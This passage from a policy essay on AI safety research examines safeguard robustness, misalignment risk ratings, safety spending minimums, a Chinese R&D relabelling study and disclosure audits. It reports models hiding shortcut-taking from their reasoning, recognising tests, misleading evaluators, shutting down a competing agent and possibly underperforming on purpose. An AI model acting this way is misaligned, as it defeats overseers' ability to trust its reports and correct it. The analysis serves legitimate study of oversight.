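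The comparison covers only two models and some kinds of request, and AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. It also measures only the effort needed to discover an attack. Once someone publishes a working method, other people may be able to copy it in minutes until the developer blocks it. AI tools may also reduce the effort attackers need, so a safeguard that hasn't changed can become weaker. AISI's finding that the best safeguards are improving and its warning that the gap is growing can both be true if capabilities are improving faster.

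Measuring misbehaviour is harder, because training can hide it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer, so anyone who judged the model by what it wrote would have reported a great improvement. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

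If those signs roughly track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a similar run without the penalty on the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably responsible. Google could detect the problem because it had a second measure, taken from the solutions instead of the model's reasoning.

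Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz notes that Google's new model recognises tests much more often than its predecessors, and finds conflicting evidence about how much this affects the results. A safety score could therefore rise partly because models have become better at recognising tests, which is itself a capability.

Even an accurate measure of risk may not reveal how good security is. As a rough formula,

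risk = chance that a model could cause a catastrophe × chance that it would try × chance that safeguards fail

Suppose the three chances are 1, 10 and 50 per cent, which multiply to a risk of 0.05 per cent. Better safeguards then cut the chance of failure from 50 to 25 per cent, while a new model raises the chance that it could cause a catastrophe from 1 to 10 per cent. The risk rises fivefold, to 0.25 per cent, even though security has improved. A company with poor safeguards can also have a low risk because its models aren't yet capable of much harm.

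ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, a Japanese news report, says that Anthropic raised its rating of its models' misalignment risk from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. In tests designed to bring out bad behaviour, the company's Claude Mythos 5 model had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a competing AI agent.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August rating on behalf of METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of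 the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

If the risk is low because AI capabilities are limited, successful capability research will remove that protection, however many results security research has produced. The protection may not last long. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR drew on extensive private data from Anthropic and agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

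## Spending targets and better reporting

Several groups of researchers want AI companies to devote a minimum share of their budgets or computing power to security research. Such a rule would give companies a reason to do more security research, but also to label more of their existing work as security research.

### Proposals for minimum shares

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made the best-known proposal in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in 2024. They want big technology firms and government research funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on a list of research problems and on making AI safe and its use ethical. The list includes interpretability, robustness, tests for dangerous abilities, defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, and reducing bias. Silva classed most work on reducing bias as ethics.

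Bengio and colleagues don't derive the one-third figure from an estimate of what solving these problems would cost. Their evidence of neglect is that only about 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety. They describe a third as comparable to the funding for capabilities, but that depends on where the rest of the budget goes. If capability research received the other two-thirds, it would still get twice as much.

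The AI Futures Project instead proposes minimum shares of computing power. The minimum for safety research would start at about 5 per cent, with a later goal of, for example, 25 per cent. The group considers 5 per cent low enough to be acceptable even if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating computing power to safety nonprofits.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a newer proposal, would have companies log all their computing and publish how much goes to capability research. In its example, capability research normally takes 66 per cent of a company's computing, falling to 20 per cent when the company slows down. Auditors would have to separate capability research from everything else, but they wouldn't have to decide how much of the rest was safety research.

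The danger thresholds in IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* involve no fixed share at all.

The percentages are hard to compare because they apply to different totals. The table applies them to Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026, which was $8.95 billion according to Tom's Hardware, including $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

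| Share | Applied to | Computing over six months ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own estimate for safety, 6% | Research computing | 0.36 |
| AI Futures Project's starting minimum, 5% | All computing | 0.45 |
| Bengio and colleagues' minimum, one-third | Research computing | 1.98 |
| AI Futures Project's later minimum, 25% | All computing | 2.24 |

A quarter of all computing amounts to more than a third of research computing. The starting minimum would be only about 25 per cent more than Anthropic may already spend, although the company would have to publish the research for it to count. These estimates are rough because the 6 per cent comes from a single week and Bengio and colleagues' budget would include salaries.

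### The case for a minimum

A spending minimum protects security research from commercial pressure. A company that moves resources to safety on its own may fall behind its competitors. Bengio and colleagues argue that, without breakthroughs in safety, developers must either risk creating unsafe systems or fall behind rivals who take more risks. If every leading company has to meet the same minimum, complying doesn't put any of them behind the others, though companies in other countries could still gain on them.

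A share of computing power is also fairly easy to check. The AI Futures Project prefers a limit on the risk each company creates, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by independent assessors. That limit addresses the danger directly, but it depends on the assessors' judgement, and companies would press them for favourable estimates. A hostile government could also use biased assessments to punish a company it disliked. If every company had to meet the same computing share, the rule would be harder to abuse this way, and officials who ignored a violation would be easier to catch.

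The group also acknowledges that a risk limit may not encourage enough long-term alignment research, because a company can meet it by keeping its current models under control. A minimum share could pay for research that won't reduce risk for several years.

As the dispute over OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge showed, a minimum needs a stated total, a period and a person who checks it.

### The case against a minimum

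A minimum for safety research rewards companies for using resources, whether or not they get results. Suppose a company with 100 million chip-hours a year must use 25 million for safety research, and its researchers find a way to run the same experiments with 15 million. The company must still use the other 10 million for safety research or break the rule. The rule helps if the researchers have other good ideas to test, but if they don't, the easiest way to comply is to run bigger versions of the same experiments.

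A minimum share of computing also does not count hiring. A company could double the staff who read transcripts and design tests without coming any closer to the minimum. A minimum share of spending would count those salaries, but it would also count pay rises. A company that doubled its safety researchers' pay would move towards the one-third target even if they did no extra work.

Companies could also meet a target by relabelling their spending. The imaginary company's security share was 50, 15 or 5 per cent, depending on which of the three classification rules was used. It would meet a one-third target only if spending were classified by purpose rather than by team or by effect, so it would probably argue for that rule.

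The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably separate safety from capability research, because a company knows far more about its own work than the regulator does and most projects mix the two. It would require companies to publish the code and results of everything they run on the computing set aside for safety. If a company used that computing for capability research, all its competitors would benefit from the results without paying for them. Auditors would see the unedited records and could let companies remove some material before publication, such as code that reveals a model's design.

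Publication gives companies less reason to cheat, but a company could still meet the rule with experiments that help nobody. It might also keep its best models and production code out of safety research to avoid exposing them, which the AI Futures Project accepts could make the research less relevant. Some capability research would still pass as safety research. For its forecasts, the group assumes that spending 25 per cent on safety advances capability as much as spending an extra 5 per cent on capability research. If only 5 per cent were officially left for capability research, that would double the effective amount.

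### Relabelling in Chinese tax returns

A Chinese tax break provides good evidence on how companies respond to a required ratio of R&D to sales. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied InnoCom, a programme that cut profit tax for firms exceeding this ratio. After a 2008 reform, qualifying firms were taxed at 15 per cent, while most firms paid 25 per cent. To qualify, small firms had to spend 6 per cent of sales on R&D, medium-sized firms 4 per cent and large firms 3 per cent. Firms also had to meet other conditions, such as employing enough graduates, and pass a special audit.

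The study used tax returns from 2008 to 2011, with about 300,000 manufacturers in each year. Many firms reported R&D just above the threshold for their size, and they didn't cluster at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms were a useful test because before the reform they already paid low taxes and had little reason to join. They showed no clear clustering then but clustered at 3 per cent afterwards, so the tax break almost certainly caused the clustering.

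To find out how much of the research was real, Chen, Liu and colleagues looked at firms' other costs. Chinese accounting rules place R&D within administrative expenses, alongside costs such as office equipment and business travel, so a firm can easily move a bill from one heading to the other. Other administrative expenses dropped suddenly at each threshold. For large firms they fell by 0.8 per cent of sales, or about a quarter of the R&D the firms needed to qualify. The researchers found no sign that firms had misreported their sales to reach the threshold.

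They then fitted a model of firms' choices to these patterns. In the model, relabelling accounts for an average of 24.2 per cent of the R&D that participating firms reported. The share ranges from 4.3 per cent for a firm near the bottom of the distribution to 42.3 per cent for one near the top. Firms with fewer good research opportunities relabel more. Real research also increased, by 16.4 per cent at the median firm.

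The 24.2 per cent is a share of all reported R&D, so the relabelled share of the *increase* must be larger. If a firm with typical figures reports 100 yuan of R&D, about 76 yuan is real, and without the tax break the firm would have spent 76 / 1.164, or about 65. The tax break therefore raised its reported R&D by about 35 yuan, of which 24, or roughly 70 per cent, was relabelling. This is only approximate because it combines an average with a median.

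Some of the drop in administrative expenses may have legitimate causes. Firms may have counted their research more carefully once the total mattered, or actually moved money from administration to research. When the researchers assumed that a quarter of the drop was genuine, their other estimates barely changed.

A larger reward also gives firms more reason to relabel other spending as R&D. In a simulation with a 6 per cent threshold, lowering the tax rate for qualifying firms from 21 to 10 per cent raised the share of reported R&D that was relabelled by almost 10 percentage points.

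Relabelling could be worse at AI companies because safety research is harder to tell from capability research than research is from office furniture. Chinese tax officials could also compare purchases with suppliers' invoices, but chip suppliers don't know which team inside an AI company used a chip at a given time.

A rule for leading AI companies would cover only a handful of firms, which makes thorough audits practical. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that when relabelling is easy, a threshold can produce real research more cheaply than an ordinary tax credit, because the government can concentrate its checks on fewer firms. Their study therefore supports a target with serious auditing more than no target, but gives little support to a target that companies check themselves.

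### What the law requires companies to disclose

The main American state laws on advanced AI focus on safety plans and incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. The main requirements of these laws don't include publishing safety spending, safety staffing or the division of computing power. The EU's AI Act comes closer on computing power, since developers of general-purpose models must document how much they used to train each model and give regulators the figure on request. That figure covers the training of one model, so it doesn't show how the company divides its research.

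In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with independent auditors assessing the controls. Gan points out that this accord, too, sets no amount of computing for safety research.

Any new disclosure law would depend on its definitions. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined each provision of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law and found that officials' ability to enforce its reporting rules would depend on undefined terms. A law that required companies to report "safety spending" without defining the term would have this weakness to an extreme degree.

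Companies' voluntary reports don't yet provide the missing information, because each company chooses what to report. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that OpenAI announced regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour one day before Anthropic published its computing shares. Readers can't compare one company's incidents with another's inputs. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic has suggested other companies regularly publish similar measurements, though it acknowledges that no standard method exists.

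### A minimum useful report

A useful report could fit on two pages. It would start with the company's definition of security research and a list of projects under each heading, so that readers who prefer another definition could recalculate the totals. The main table might look like this one for an invented company.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research only ($ million) | 1,000 | 1,200 | +20% |
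| Security research only ($ million) | 100 | 130 | +30% |
| Dual-purpose research ($ million) | 400 | 480 | +20% |
| Capability research only, in year 1 prices ($ million) | 1,000 | 1,283 | +28% |
| Security research only, in year 1 prices ($ million) | 100 | 112 | +12% |
| Attacks from a fixed set that get past safeguards | 8% | 6% | Better |
| Sabotage attempts by the newest model that the monitor misses | 10% | 14% | Worse |

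For each of the first three rows, the company would list researchers' time in FTE, computing in chip-hours, and other costs. Dean and Larsen's proposed log could supply the computing figures. Each entry would record a job's chip-hours and details such as the type of work, user, chip, model and data. The company would weight the hours by type of chip, so that an hour on an old chip counted for less.

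Listing dual-purpose research in a separate row prevents a common argument about whether it counts as security. Security research alone is 6.7 per cent of the invented company's budget in the first year, but the share rises to 33.3 per cent if dual-purpose work is included, which is just enough to meet the target set by Bengio and colleagues. Anthropic's 6 per cent also depends on how such work is classified. Soni reports that the company counted computing as capability work when it served safety and capability equally, which makes its estimate conservative. If such work used 10 per cent of its research computing, counting it as safety would raise the share from 6 to 16 per cent.

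Regulators would benefit from the separate row too. In Gan's model, a regulator who doesn't know whether safety research also advances capability may choose a rule that leaves the probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than it needs to be.

After correcting for prices, capability research gained more in people and computing than security research did, even though the first rows show security spending growing faster in dollars. In this example, pay rises by 25 per cent and the price of computing falls by 20 per cent. Security research spends 80 per cent of its budget on people and capability research only 30 per cent, so prices rise by 16 per cent for security and fall by 6.5 per cent for capability. The report would include the basket of inputs for each kind of research.

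The last two rows are included because even correct inputs don't measure protection. The safeguards improved against the fixed attacks, but the monitor became less reliable against the new model. A company might train its systems to do well on the published tests, so someone else should choose the tests and keep some of them private. The AI Futures Project recommends private tests for measuring capability for the same reason. It also warns that companies might deliberately make models underperform if high scores led to stricter rules.

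A report with only the first three rows would still be better than a single percentage. The price correction could come later, since it takes more work and the spending figures are useful without it.

### Secrecy, confidential reports and audits

Companies' strongest objection would be that competitors could learn their plans. A sudden rise in training computing may reveal that a large new model is coming, and a list of projects may reveal which ideas look promising. Secrecy on this scale is fairly recent, though. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* points out that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020, and that Google published detailed research in 2022 on how computing, data and design affect a model's abilities. Those companies had less to lose then and may not be able to publish as much today, but a table of yearly totals reveals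 far less than those papers did.

Companies could also publish the sensitive rows a year late. Competitors would learn little from last year's chip-hours, and anyone studying a trend would lack only the latest year's data. Companies should publish the test results sooner, because a warning about a failing monitor may be useless a year later.

Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, which would suit the most sensitive figures. Published industry totals protect companies less well when few companies report. If only two do, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. Totals also hide the worst performer. If three companies of equal size devote 18, 9 and 3 per cent of their research to security, the public sees only the industry average of 10 per cent. A government that receives the separate figures can act on them, but outsiders have to trust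 it to do so.

Auditors could check the figures without publishing the details. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, and they would check the metrics and report incidents. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require such access from the start of a model's development. A legal requirement would matter most for companies that wouldn't grant access voluntarily.

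The records may not be ready to audit. Gan notes that Anthropic plans its computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and that its 6 per cent estimate relies on best-effort labels for one week. Auditors can't check what nobody recorded, so the first requirement should be to keep the records.

With a log, random checks would catch crude relabelling cheaply. If a fraction m of the chip-hours labelled as security research were really something else, and an auditor checked n jobs chosen at random in proportion to their chip-hours, the chance of finding at least one false label would be

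1 − (1 − m)^n

If 5 per cent of the hours were mislabelled, checking 100 jobs would give an auditor a 99.4 per cent chance of finding at least one false label. If 1 per cent were mislabelled, the chance would be 63 per cent. These figures hold only if the log is complete and the auditor recognises a false label on sight. The second assumption is reasonable for a training run disguised as a safety test, but not for dual-purpose research.

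Dean and Larsen think that companies determined to cheat could get around a basic log, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total computing, the log would be accurate enough to distinguish a company that spends 66 per cent on capability research from one that spends 20 per cent. It would be too inaccurate to enforce a 5 per cent minimum for safety research, because the possible error would be larger than the minimum.
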